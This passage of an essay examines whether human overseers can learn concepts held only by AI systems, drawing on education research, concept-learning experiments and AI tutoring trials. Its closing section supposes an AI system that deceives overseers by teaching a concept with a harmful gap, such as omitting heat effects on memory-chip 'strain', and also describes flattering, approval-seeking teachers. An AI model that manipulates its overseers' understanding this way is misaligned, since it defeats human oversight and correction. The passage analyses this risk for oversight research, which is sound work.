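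Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on another model, Mistral 7B. They trained one word on short answers and another on answers suitable for schoolchildren. Most of the synonyms the model gave made sense, such as "brief" for the first and "childlike" for the second. But for the second it also gave "poornessily", a nonexistent word that it said meant making things simple and easy to understand. The researchers suspect the model was trying to write the new word itself, which it had never had to do in training.

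People already had all these concepts. When Park and colleagues instead described what they wanted in plain English, they got about the same results for short answers and better results for child-friendly ones. The experiments are useful for testing the method because the right definition is known, but they don't show that the method can explain a concept people lack.

Two other experiments come closer to teaching people a machine's concepts. In one, described in the earlier paper on vocabulary, Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the answers it scored highest and lowest. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was extremely good in this sense, but refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was extremely *not* good. Across 50 answers of each kind, Gemma's average score was 3.8 out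 of 5 for the first kind and 3.2 for the second. The researchers also noticed that refusals were often the answers Gemma scored lowest, so a person could learn something about how Gemma scores answers by seeing how it responds to the word.

In the other experiment, the concept was "more probable according to a stronger Gemini model", which has no obvious everyday description. The new word worked in 67% of cases, while showing Gemma five examples worked in 28%. So a word can convey a concept that is hard to get across with a few examples, at least from one model to another. The researchers didn't try to teach that concept to a person. A person given the new word would still have to learn what it meant.

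### Teaching in conversation

The grandmasters saw the same kind of material regardless of what they already knew, and they couldn't ask questions. Kim and colleagues think a language model could teach better by tracking what each learner knows and finds confusing. In their proposal, *agentic interpretability*, the model also offers explanations without being asked, and the learner gradually develops an understanding of how the model works.

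They base the proposal partly on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's *zone of proximal development*, the range of tasks a learner can do with help but not yet alone. Lessons below this range teach nothing new, and the learner can't follow lessons above it. Schut and colleagues chose world champions as pupils because they hoped AlphaZero's concepts would fall within the champions' range. A tutor that could find each learner's range might be able to start with weaker players and build up to the same concepts.

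Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play. It could then introduce a new concept under an invented name, "super_chess_37", set puzzles just beyond what the player can manage, and explain the idea in small steps as the player asks questions. The example is hypothetical and includes no results from real learners.

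They also suggest holding such conversations while researchers alter the model's internal workings. A researcher could switch off some of the model's connections and ask it to explain what changed, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. An explanation that didn't match what the researcher had done could reveal a mistake or an attempt to mislead.

The method would be hard to evaluate because the learner's replies shape the lesson. Two people with the same background will ask different questions and so be taught differently, and the same person can't take the course twice as a beginner. Researchers could use other language models in place of human learners, which would be cheap and repeatable. But the "lack" example shows that a model can respond correctly to an explanation that means nothing to a person, so relying on model learners would be risky.

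A tutor would also have to stop learners from settling for a simpler idea. After Kim's 2023 talk, an audience member asked how people could learn complex machine concepts without reverting to an easier interpretation, as many researchers do with p-values. Kim had no answer, and said that researchers would need to study people as closely as they study machines.

Chess would be a good place to start. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies, so they can find out why it rejected their plan. Researchers could give one group of players this option, show another group only the fixed lines, and then test both groups on the same new puzzles.

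## How long concept learning takes and what shortens it

Kepler took up to 25 years to arrive at a force from the Sun, while the grandmasters improved after one short course on AlphaZero's ideas. This doesn't mean that grandmasters learn faster than Kepler did, because he had to invent his concept and they only had to learn theirs. It helps to keep three clocks apart:

- *Invention* runs from the first work on a problem until somebody has the new concept.
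- *Learning* runs from a person's first lesson until they can use a concept that someone or something else already has.
- *Spread* runs from the first person who has the concept until most of a community uses it.

For overseers, the main delay is the time it takes to learn a concept, because the AI system already has it. The time a concept takes to spread also matters if many people have to use it, or have to trust the few who do.

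### Teaching students about force

The best measurements of older learners come from physics courses. Students arrive with common-sense beliefs about what makes things move, many of which conflict with Newton's physics. In 1985 Halloun and Hestenes found that ordinary university teaching changed these beliefs very little, no matter which of four very different professors taught the course.

The usual test is the Force Concept Inventory, a set of multiple-choice questions that someone who has never studied physics can understand. Each question has five options, and the wrong ones come from interviews with students. Someone who thinks about motion in a consistently non-Newtonian way may therefore score below the 20% expected from guessing.

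Richard Hake, in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* (1998), compared 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students at high schools, colleges and universities. They had taken this test or an earlier version of it before and after the course. Hake measured each course by its *normalized gain*, the share of the possible improvement that the class achieved:

*g* = (average after − average before) / (100 − average before)

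A class that goes from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.5, and so does one that goes from 80% to 90%.

The 14 courses that relied on lectures had an average gain of 0.23. The 48 courses with interactive teaching, in which students work on problems, discuss them and get immediate feedback, averaged 0.48. A class that started at 40% would finish at about 54% with lectures and 69% with interactive teaching. No course reached a gain of 0.7.

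Hake had asked teachers to send in their results, and he acknowledges that this favours outstanding courses. Teachers who adopt new methods may also be more committed than those who don't. *Secondary analysis of teaching methods in introductory physics* (Von Korff, Archibeque and colleagues, 2016) instead uses published results from about 600 classes with 45,000 students. Interactive teaching again did significantly better. The size of the class, the type of institution and its students' average SAT scores made no difference to the gain. But researchers may not publish poor results, and gains varied widely within each kind of teaching.

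The length of a whole course may overstate the time students need. *Sixteen years of Collaborative Learning through Active Sense-making in Physics* (2012) describes an interactive course at the University of California, Davis, that spent only about 3.3 weeks on motion and forces. The 898 students tested averaged 31% beforehand and had a normalized gain of 0.39, which puts their final average at about 58%. That average could mean that most students understood about half of the material, or that about half of them understood nearly all of it.

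### How ideas spread

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die and "a new generation grows up that is familiar ...", not because the opponents are convinced. If he was right, a new concept would take decades to spread, however quickly one person could learn it.

Researchers who tested whether older scientists resist new ideas have mostly found little evidence that they do. Age was only a minor factor in who accepted evolution after Darwin, and older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones.

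Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, identified 452 leading life scientists who died while still active in research. They compared 3,076 small fields in which these scientists had worked with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field than expected, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, these extra papers made up for the whole decline. They drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

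The presence of an eminent scientist can keep other people's ideas out of a field. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the leading scientists had done this by using their influence over funding or journals. Instead, outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge them. The researchers studied ordinary work in the life sciences rather than revolutions in basic concepts, and they counted papers without measuring what anyone believed or understood.

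A lack of evidence can also delay the spread of an idea. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move. Geologists could understand this claim from the start, but most accepted it only in about 1967, after new evidence had appeared. Similarly, biologists soon accepted evolution, but from the 1880s until about 1920 few of them thought natural selection was its main cause.

Personal contact and training also matter. *The power of a good idea* applies models of epidemics to the spread of Feynman diagrams, which physicists draw to help calculate how particles interact. After the Second World War, the diagrams caught on fastest in Japan, where new institutions helped spread them. Physicists in the United States and the Soviet Union had lost informal contact with each other just before the diagrams appeared.

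An AI company could avoid some of these delays by paying a small team to learn a concept. But the team's managers, and perhaps a regulator, would still have to believe a warning stated in terms they didn't understand.

### The durations side by side

The table brings together cases from all three clocks.

| Clock | Learner | Concept | Duration | Share who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Kepler | A force from the Sun | Up to 25 years | One success |
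| Invention | Faraday and Maxwell | The electromagnetic field | 33 years | One success |
| Invention | Darwin | Natural selection | About 2 years | One success |
| Learning | Young children | Using counting to produce an exact number | 1.5–3 years after learning to recite the list | Almost all |
| Learning | American school students | Fractions | Several years of lessons | About half of those taking the SAT |
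| Learning | Primary pupils with special lessons | A heavier kind of material | 2.5 years | Over 60%, against about 30% with ordinary lessons |
| Learning | Physics students | Newtonian force | One introductory course | Average gain of 0.23 with lectures, 0.48 with interactive teaching |
| Learning | Four grandmasters | AlphaZero's chess ideas | One short course | 47% of puzzles solved, up from 25% |
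| Spread | Go professionals | Better moves, learned from AI programs | Under 2 years until improvement levelled off | Unknown |
| Spread | Geologists | Moving continents | About 55 years | Most |

The invention rows include only successes. In the learning rows, older learners can make progress within weeks or months, but many don't finish. The Go players probably improved so quickly because they could test a new move by playing it and seeing who won. Geologists couldn't test their ideas about continents this way.

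### An illustrative budget

Whether overseers could keep up depends on how much they would have to learn before the next model came out. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026) mentions that Google's Gemini Flash went from version 3.5 in May 2026 to version 3.8 in September, and that its score on a test of computer tasks rose from 76% to 89%. That suggests about four months between substantially different models, although there was at least one version in between, and Google's most powerful models may follow a different schedule.

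Every other figure in this budget is an assumption:

- Overseers need 40 unfamiliar concepts to judge the new model.
- Each concept takes a learner 100 hours.
- Half of the learners succeed.
- Three people must end up holding each concept, so that they can check one another.
- The company has 50 specialists.
- Each specialist can study for 100 hours a month.

To get three successful learners for each of 40 concepts, the company has to teach 240 individual courses, which take 24,000 hours. Its specialists have a combined 5,000 hours a month, so the teaching would take 4.8 months. They would fall slightly further behind with every release.

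The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Favourable value | Time needed | Unfavourable value | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 10 | 1.2 months | 4,000 | 40 years |
| Hours per concept | 20 | 1 month | 500 | 2 years |
| Share of learners who succeed | 90% | 2.7 months | 25% | 9.6 months |
| People needed per concept | 1 | 1.6 months | 10 | 16 months |
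| Number of specialists | 200 | 1.2 months | 10 | 2 years |

The result is uncertain mainly because nobody knows how many concepts a new model has that people lack, or how many of those an overseer would need. The chess study gives little guidance, because it covered a single game and left out concepts that another network couldn't learn. Doubling the hours per concept would do as much harm as doubling the number of concepts, but the hours are much less uncertain. A company could measure them by teaching a few people, and it could hire more specialists.

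The budget also assumes that people can learn the concepts in any order. If each of six concepts depended on the one before, a specialist would need at least six months to reach the last, and hiring more people wouldn't help. Similarly, pupils can't understand fractions until they understand division.

The budget is also too optimistic because it leaves out the time needed to find the concepts, prepare the lessons, and relearn what people forget. An overseer who learned a concept in January might need to study it again before using it in June.

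### Being given the concept, with good lessons

Learners save by far the most time when they don't have to invent the concept themselves. Newton published his laws of motion about 80 years after Kepler's main work on planetary forces, while the students at Davis achieved well over a third of the possible improvement after a few weeks of classes.

But those students had definitions, equations and three centuries of worked problems. The grandmasters had only examples, because the researchers couldn't say exactly what the examples had in common. Overseers might not have to invent a concept that a machine already has, but they might still have to work out how to teach it.

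Good lessons also take time to develop. When Paul D'Alessandris, a teacher in Hake's survey, first used his own materials in a calculus-based class, the class had a gain of 0.34. A comparable class a year later had a gain of 0.47, and a class of 15 that autumn had 0.63. He hoped the improvement came from changes to his workbook. If overseers had to learn new concepts every four months, their teachers would often be teaching a concept for the first time.

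Having students try to solve a problem before they are taught the method, an approach called productive failure, may also help. *DIY productive failure* reports that this improved performance in a large biology course compared with active teaching. Its literature search found only one earlier study comparing productive failure with active teaching that included feedback and guidance, so it is hard to say how much time the approach would save. It also requires a teacher who knows the method, and such a teacher is easier to find for biology than for a concept that only a machine has.

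### Choosing who learns

Records from educational software suggest that companies should look for people who already know something relevant, rather than people who learn fast in general. Koedinger and colleagues studied these records in 2023 and found that a typical student needed about 7 attempts at a skill to reach 80% accuracy. Students at the 75th percentile of starting knowledge needed about 4 attempts, and those at the 25th needed about 13. Learning speed made less difference, with students at the 75th percentile needing about 7 attempts and those at the 25th about 8.

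The finding about starting knowledge is more secure than the one about learning speed. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 26 of the 27 datasets, using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The differences in starting knowledge stayed about the same, but the estimated differences in learning speed typically more than doubled, so it may be worth looking for fast learners after all.

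Motivation matters too. In 1995 D'Alessandris taught the same material to a day class, which had a gain of 0.47, and a night class, which had a gain of 0.64. He described the night students as seven to ten years older and much more dedicated, perhaps because they were paying for the course themselves. Overseers would be adults doing a paid job, so they might be more like the night students than like average students.

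What would count as a head start is less clear for a concept nobody has. An expert in computer memory would presumably learn about the transistor attack faster than a lawyer. But for a concept that spans existing fields, a company might not know which experts to choose.

### AI tutors

AI tutors could help if they teach learners instead of doing the work for them. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) recounts a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with unrestricted access did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a version that guided students step by step largely removed the harm.

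*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a trial in which 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI for this scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, a difference that could be due to chance. Students without AI had also forgotten some of what they learned, and their average score fell from about 57% to 50%.

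How students used the AI seemed to matter. Those who had it explain things kept most of their advantage after a week, while those who had it write for them did not. But students chose for themselves how to use it, and only 9% of them relied on it purely to do the work.

StudentBench tested tutoring on a larger scale. Northcutt and colleagues at the company Handshake AI gave 2,383 people a practice version of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Participants then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. Those with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or roughly two more correct answers out of 27. AI and human tutors were statistically equivalent overall, though not on the verbal section alone. The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents a session.

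Smaller trials had similar results. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the company Eedi, reports that 165 British pupils did at least as well with an AI tutor as with human tutors. Human experts checked every message the AI tutor drafted and could rewrite it. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* describes a trial in which university physics students learned more in less time with an AI tutor than in an interactive class.

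The results are less encouraging for programming. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies and found an average benefit too small to distinguish from zero. Contractor and Reyes also mention a study in which developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a test taken without AI.

The design of the tutor may explain some of these differences. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 adults practised setting up equations and got different kinds of help after each attempt. The findings suggest that AI tutors help most by guiding learners to correct their own mistakes, rather than by explaining the mistakes more precisely.

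Contractor and Reyes's figures give a rough idea of how much time an AI tutor might save. Studying without AI raised students' scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI added another 0.28, or about a quarter more. If the same ratio held for a 100-hour course, learners could reach the same level in about 78 hours, and the specialists in the budget would need 3.8 months instead of 4.8, which is just fast enough to keep up. But going from 35 minutes to 100 hours is a large extrapolation, and a quarter more learning wouldn't help much if there were 4,000 concepts.

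All of these trials taught concepts that some people already understood. The tutors could draw on many human explanations of algebra and gene editing, and researchers could check whether the tutors were right. An AI tutor would have no such explanations to draw on when teaching a concept that only a machine has.

### Dividing the concepts among specialists

Scientists already cope with having too much to learn by specialising and working in teams. In the budget, 50 specialists can share 40 concepts so nobody has to learn more than a few. If each overseer had to learn all 40, each would need 4,000 hours of study, or more than three years at 100 hours a month.

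Dividing the concepts among specialists creates a problem when they have to reach one decision. Suppose 40 small teams, one for each concept, examine a plan. If they decide by majority vote, the one team that understands the transistor attack will lose 39 to 1, because nothing in the other teams' concepts would show them the danger.

Suppose the company instead let any team veto a plan, and each team wrongly objected to 5% of safe plans, independently of the others. Only about 13% of safe plans (0.95⁴⁰) would get past all 40 teams. Managers would soon want to overrule some of the objections, and to know which ones, they would need to understand the concepts behind them.

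Some dangers might also depend on two concepts. One team might know that a plan heats a memory chip in an unusual pattern, and another might know that this pattern is dangerous, while neither knows enough to object. Forty concepts form 780 pairs. A person who learned five concepts would cover ten pairs, so covering every pair would take at least 78 people and 39,000 hours of study, even if nobody failed. That exceeds the original budget of 24,000 hours and still leaves out dangers that depend on three concepts.

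## How to tell whether a person has learned a concept

The budget for teaching overseers was based on the assumption that half of the learners would succeed, so a company would also need a way to find out which learners had succeeded. Ordinary exams and the learners' own opinions are poor guides, because a person can repeat a definition, solve the set problems and sincerely feel that they understand without having the concept.

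### Words without the concept

Students tend to believe that a moving object carries a kind of push inside it, called impetus, and stops when the push runs out (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016, *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*), but Newton's physics has no such push.

A student who believes in impetus can still calculate the force that gives a 2 kg ball an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. The formula is *F* = *ma*, so they only have to multiply two numbers to get 6 newtons. Asking for a definition won't reveal the misunderstanding either, because they can recite Newton's law while taking "force" to mean impetus. Interpreting a new term through an old concept in this way is called *assimilation*.

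A question with no numbers is a better test of whether a person has learned a concept. For example, someone throws a ball straight up, and the examiner asks which forces act on it while it is rising. If we ignore the air, Newton's answer is gravity alone. A student who believes in impetus will add an upward force left over from the throw.

The Force Concept Inventory, the test used in Hake's survey of physics courses, relies on questions of this sort, and a wrong answer gives a clue to what the student believes instead. Students in the survey's lecture courses made only small gains on the test. Most of them presumably passed the course, so many could probably solve standard problems while keeping much of their old theory.

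### Old concepts that survive

People who have learned a new concept may still have the old one. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, looked for signs of this by timing 65 college students as they judged 200 short statements true or false. The statements covered ten subjects, including fractions, germs, evolution and heat. Science and untaught intuition agree on half of the statements and conflict on the other half, as in this set from astronomy.

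| | True according to science | False according to science |
|---|---|---|
| True according to intuition | The moon revolves around the Earth | The sun revolves around the Earth |
| False according to intuition | The Earth revolves around the sun | The sun revolves around the moon |

Statements in a set have the same form, so a slower answer to one of them can't be due to more complicated wording.

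Learning science does not seem to erase the old theory. Students got 84% of statements right when science and intuition agreed, but only 63% when they conflicted. On the conflicting statements about mechanics and evolution, they did no better than chance. They also took longer over conflicting statements in all ten subjects, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The delay remained when the researchers counted only correct answers.

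Shtulman and Valcarcel report that the delay was longer for subjects people master late, such as evolution, than for those mastered in childhood. But the times they list for each subject show the reverse, with average delays of 0.30 seconds for the late subjects and 0.38 for the early ones.

Their fuller study, published in 2012, tested 150 students on 50 concepts and found a conflict for 86% of the concepts. Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think* gives the average delay as almost half a second. Bonar's *Science Fact or Fiction* reports that students' overall scores ranged from 59% to 89%.

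The best students were especially slow on the conflicting statements. This counts against the simpler explanation that people take longer to recall counterintuitive ideas because they learn them less thoroughly. If that were the reason, the best students should have had the shortest delays. Some of the statements are also disputable. The researchers count "fire is composed of matter" as false, but a flame is largely hot gas, so a careful student might hesitate and then answer "true".

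Experts provide a better test because they should know the science thoroughly. Shtulman and Harrington tested ten science professors, whose average age was about 65, and younger and older non-scientists. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* (Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues, 2021) tested 25 physicists on a different set of statements. The table shows how much worse and slower people were when science and intuition conflicted.

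| People tested | Loss of accuracy | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 104 college students | 18 points | 0.36 seconds |
| 10 science professors | 9 points | 0.46 seconds |
| 25 physicists, on biology | 13 points | 0.27 seconds |
| 25 physicists, on physics | 16 points | 0.64 seconds |

The professors made fewer mistakes than other older people, but their delay wasn't reliably shorter. With only ten professors, the study could easily have missed a difference. *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024) also points out that each professor was an expert in only some of the ten subjects.

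That objection doesn't apply to the physicists, who had a longer delay in their own field than in biology. They got 96% of the physics statements right when science and intuition agreed and 81% when the two conflicted. During the conflicting statements, brain scans showed more activity in frontal areas that help people hold back a response. This fits the idea that the physicists were suppressing an old belief, though a question that was hard for another reason might have a similar effect.

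Shtulman and Young tried to reduce the conflict by giving 138 students a seven-minute lesson on either life or matter that named and corrected common misconceptions. In the subject students had studied, the gap in accuracy between intuitive and counterintuitive statements fell from 10 points to 4. Students also answered faster after the lesson, but they sped up just as much in the subject they hadn't studied. In another experiment, students who saw scientific diagrams between statements were more accurate than those who saw everyday photographs, but no faster.

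A delay therefore doesn't show that someone has failed to learn a concept, since even a person who knows it well may always need a moment to set the old one aside. Half a second makes no difference to an overseer who has an hour to review a plan. Mistakes matter more. The physicists got nearly one in five conflicting statements wrong in their own field, and an overseer approving an AI agent's actions every few seconds might do worse, accepting actions that look safe only in terms of the old concept.

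Everyday life may help old theories persist. Shtulman and Harrington note that people still talk about sunrise, and that coats still feel as if they produce heat. Similarly, using a computer every day would strengthen an overseer's belief that memory chips keep whatever people store in them. The experiment with diagrams suggests that an on-screen reminder beside each decision might help.

With practice, people might eventually use the new concept automatically in place of the old one. Experts often practise formal reasoning until it becomes effortless, according to *Intuitive or rational* in Physics Today. *From Knowledge to Intuition* (Schoenmakers and De Neys, 2026) describes a project that compares people's first answers with their considered ones to find out when this happens with scientific concepts.

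### Feeling sure

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand everyday mechanisms. They called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure.

1. People learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
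3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these things work.
4. They answered a question about each mechanism that required them to understand it, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their own understanding lower after they had tried to give an explanation. They had overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, or of procedures, such as cooking pasta. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that when people understand what something does, they wrongly assume they also understand how it works. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, also found this illusion of understanding in studies with 607 people.

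A fall in someone's rating of their own understanding of a thing doesn't measure the gaps in what they know about it. In *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, people who had explained helicopters or zips also lowered their ratings for speedometers, and *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports the same pattern in three further experiments. Trying to explain anything may make people more modest. An examiner therefore has to read the explanation, not just ask the learner how it went.

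Getting explanations from an AI system may make the illusion stronger. In *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov and Felmer (2025) gave 102 university students four questions, such as how zips work. One group put the questions to a version of ChatGPT that returned explanations prepared in advance. A second group read the same explanations without knowing where they came from, and a third got no help. The students then predicted how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and rated it.

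Ratings fell most in the chatbot group, by 0.54 points more than in the group that read the same texts and 0.90 points more than in the group without help. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on the experiment, adds that the chatbot group's explanations were less accurate than the readers'. The two groups had the same information, so the difference probably came from how they received it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system.

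Explanations of AI systems can make people feel they understand more than they do. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts meant to make AI systems easier to understand. Adding an AI-written explanation raised people's ratings of both their understanding and their trust, and trust rose more than twice as much among people with at least a master's degree as among the rest. But higher ratings may not mean better understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations of it, yet were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

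### A different rule that fits the lessons

Learners can also form the wrong concept, and the order of the lessons affects how likely this is. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, showed people animations in which a "magic egg" with stripes and spots touched a stick and changed its length. The hidden rule was:

new length = stripes × old length − spots

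In one experiment, people tried to work out how an egg's markings change the length of a stick. For example, an egg with 2 stripes and 1 spot turns a stick of 3 segments into one of 5. People saw three examples and guessed the rule, then saw three more and guessed again. One group first saw eggs with only stripes, then eggs with both stripes and spots. Another group saw the same two sets in the opposite order. By the end, both groups had all six examples on the screen.

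| Result at the end | Stripes first | Both features first |
|---|---|---|
| Described the correct rule | 38% | 6% |
| Correct predictions for new eggs and sticks (guessing would give 6%) | 45% | 23% |

Of the people who worked out from the first three examples that one feature multiplies, 79% went on to find the whole rule. Most people who started with both features invented a complicated rule, such as one about whether the egg had more stripes than spots. When these people later saw the simple examples, half of them kept their complicated rule or added to it.

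Zhao and colleagues explain this with a computer model of a learner who can consider only a few ideas at a time. The model has a library of pieces, which at first contains the numbers of stripes, spots and segments, a few small whole numbers, and the operations of adding, subtracting and multiplying. It combines pieces into possible rules and favours those that fit the examples. If *z* is a rule, *D* the examples and *L* the library, then

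*P*(*z* | *D*, *L*) ∝ *P*(*D* | *z*) × *P*(*z* | *L*)

The first factor on the right measures how well the rule predicts the examples, and the second measures how readily the library produces the rule. When the model finds a good rule, it stores the rule and its parts in the library as single pieces. A learner who has already stored "stripes × old length" only has to subtract the spots, while one who hasn't must find the whole combination at once. An alternative model that couldn't store and reuse rules didn't reproduce the difference between the two groups.

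In another version, the last three eggs always had exactly one stripe, so all six examples fitted both the original rule and "stripes × (old length − spots)". Of 106 people, 26 described the original rule and only one described the alternative. When the researchers swapped the two sets of examples in a later experiment, 11 of 126 people described the original and 5 the alternative. Two people who agreed about every example could therefore disagree about the next egg. For an egg with 2 stripes and 1 spot and a stick with 3 segments, the original rule gives 5 segments and the alternative gives 4.

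Everyone in these experiments could already multiply and subtract, and the task took about ten minutes, so people were combining skills they already had rather than changing their basic concepts. Even so, an overseer who has seen all the evidence may have missed the concept it was meant to teach. If so, it would be worth trying the lessons in a different order before concluding that the overseer can't learn it.

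### A worked test for an overseer

In an invented example, engineers who look after the vault learn from an AI system that memory chips can be under "strain". Strain builds up when a program writes to neighbouring cells in quick alternation, and beyond a certain level the chip's stored data starts to change. The engineers already think about a chip's workload, which is the total amount a program writes to it. An engineer who assimilates the new word to this existing concept will take strain to be a kind of heavy workload.

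| Program | Verdict based on workload | Verdict based on strain |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a lot, alternating between neighbouring cells | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Writes very little, to cells far apart | Safe | Safe |
| Writes a lot, to cells far apart | Dangerous | Safe |
| Writes little, in quick bursts that alternate between neighbours | Safe | Dangerous |

Only the last two programs distinguish the concepts. If both concepts give the same answer to nine out of ten exam questions, someone who thinks only about workload will score 90%. Examiners should therefore score the questions where the answers differ separately. On 20 of these, a learner who relies on workload should get almost none right, and one who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more.

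Test cases should be unfamiliar to the learner, and preferably chosen by someone who didn't write the lessons. If every lesson used the same model of chip, the test should use others. It should also include combinations the lessons left out, such as the egg with two stripes and a spot. Examiners should score the learner's final decision, not what the learner mentions along the way, since some grandmasters named AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

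Each learner should judge some cases with no time limit and others at the pace of the real job. If their score on conflicting cases falls only when they have to hurry, they have the concept but can't yet rely on it at that speed. The company could then slow the work down or add reminders. If they do badly either way, they need more teaching.

Learners should also predict what real chips will do before anyone runs the programs, and state how likely they think each outcome is. This gives the examiners answers that don't depend on the teacher's opinion. They can score a prediction by taking the difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and squaring it. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A learner who is 90% sure every time but right only 60% of the time averages

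0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33

which is worse than admitting ignorance.

Finally, the tasks should vary. A learner might sort programs by how much strain they cause, find the dangerous step in a long program, rewrite it to make it safe, and explain in writing why the new version works. Carey's consistency criterion applies because someone who has only memorised a trick may manage just one or two of these tasks.

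A learner who passed could use the concept in cases like those on the test. But even a perfect score on 20 cases doesn't rule out a fairly high error rate. Someone who gets one case in seven wrong would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes. To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, the learner would have to judge about 300 cases without a mistake.

People could also pass the test even if strain doesn't exist, because a false concept such as caloric can give good predictions until a new kind of case comes up. And an overseer who thinks of strain during a test about strain might not think of it at work, where a dangerous program might arrive among hundreds of harmless ones. The company could check this by adding a few known cases to the ordinary work without warning, and again months later in case people have forgotten.

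## Whether an overseer can learn from the system being overseen

An engineer who passes every test on "strain" in memory chips has learned the concept in the lessons, but it may be the wrong concept. The error is harder to detect when the lessons came from the AI system that the engineer will later have to judge.

### How a teacher can shape the judge

The argument for worrying about this has four steps.

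1. The system is often the only one that has the concept.
2. So the overseer has to learn it from the system's lessons or examples.
3. The concept the overseer learns affects what they will count as a mistake.
4. So a misleading system can influence the overseer's standards as well as the evidence they see.

Suppose strain builds up much faster in a hot chip, but the system doesn't teach the engineers this. Everything else it teaches is correct, and the engineers confirm it on chips at room temperature. Later the system proposes running a program in a hot server room. The engineers see the temperature readings but approve the plan, because their concept of strain doesn't include temperature. More readings wouldn't help them the way a second camera could help expose a doctored picture.

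The third step has limits because learners keep their old concepts. The engineers would still recognise a data loss after it happened. The system has most influence when overseers must decide before any harm occurs, or when they cannot recognise the harm without the new concept.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe mathematically how an evaluator's concepts affect their feedback. If *v*ᵢ is how much the evaluator values some feature of the system's behaviour, *a*ᵢ how far that feature is really present, and *b*ᵢ how far the evaluator believes it is, then

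true value = Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

feedback = Σ *b*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

Lang and Forré mention an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes it only hovered in front of the ball, and people watching the video gave it credit for a grasp. The feature "grasped the ball" was absent (*a* = 0), but the evaluators believed it was present (*b* = 1). Lang and Forré suggest working out what the evaluator believed and linking the feedback to that belief, so the robot would learn that people like grasping.

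A misleading lesson can change *b*, as when engineers who know nothing about heat believe their data is safe. It can also affect which features are in the sums. If some harm could be described only with the new concept, and the lessons left out the part of the concept needed to describe it, neither sum would have a term for that harm. Even a perfect record of the engineers' beliefs wouldn't supply the missing term.

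There is some evidence that the effects of incorrect teaching persist after the teaching ends. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a study in which people classified architectural styles with the help of an AI system's written explanations. Incorrect explanations made people worse at the task both while they had the AI's help and when they later worked alone. In that study, experts already knew the right answers, so someone could correct what people had wrongly learned.

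### Three kinds of teacher

An honest system tries to teach a concept as the system itself uses it, but can still explain it incorrectly. Kim and colleagues, who favour learning from models in conversation, accept that models have little understanding of why they do some things well and others badly. They compare models to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to explain the grammar.

Developers might instead have trained the system to earn approval. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of AI systems that compete to have a human judge choose their answer. Although the judge wants the better-informed answer and the systems aim only to be chosen, their false answers can become concentrated on safe, flattering ones, especially when one system starts with a stronger reputation for expertise. A teacher trained this way might offer whatever version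 of a concept learners accept most easily, which could be their old concept under a new name.

A deceptive system might teach accurately except where the overseer's understanding would threaten its plan.

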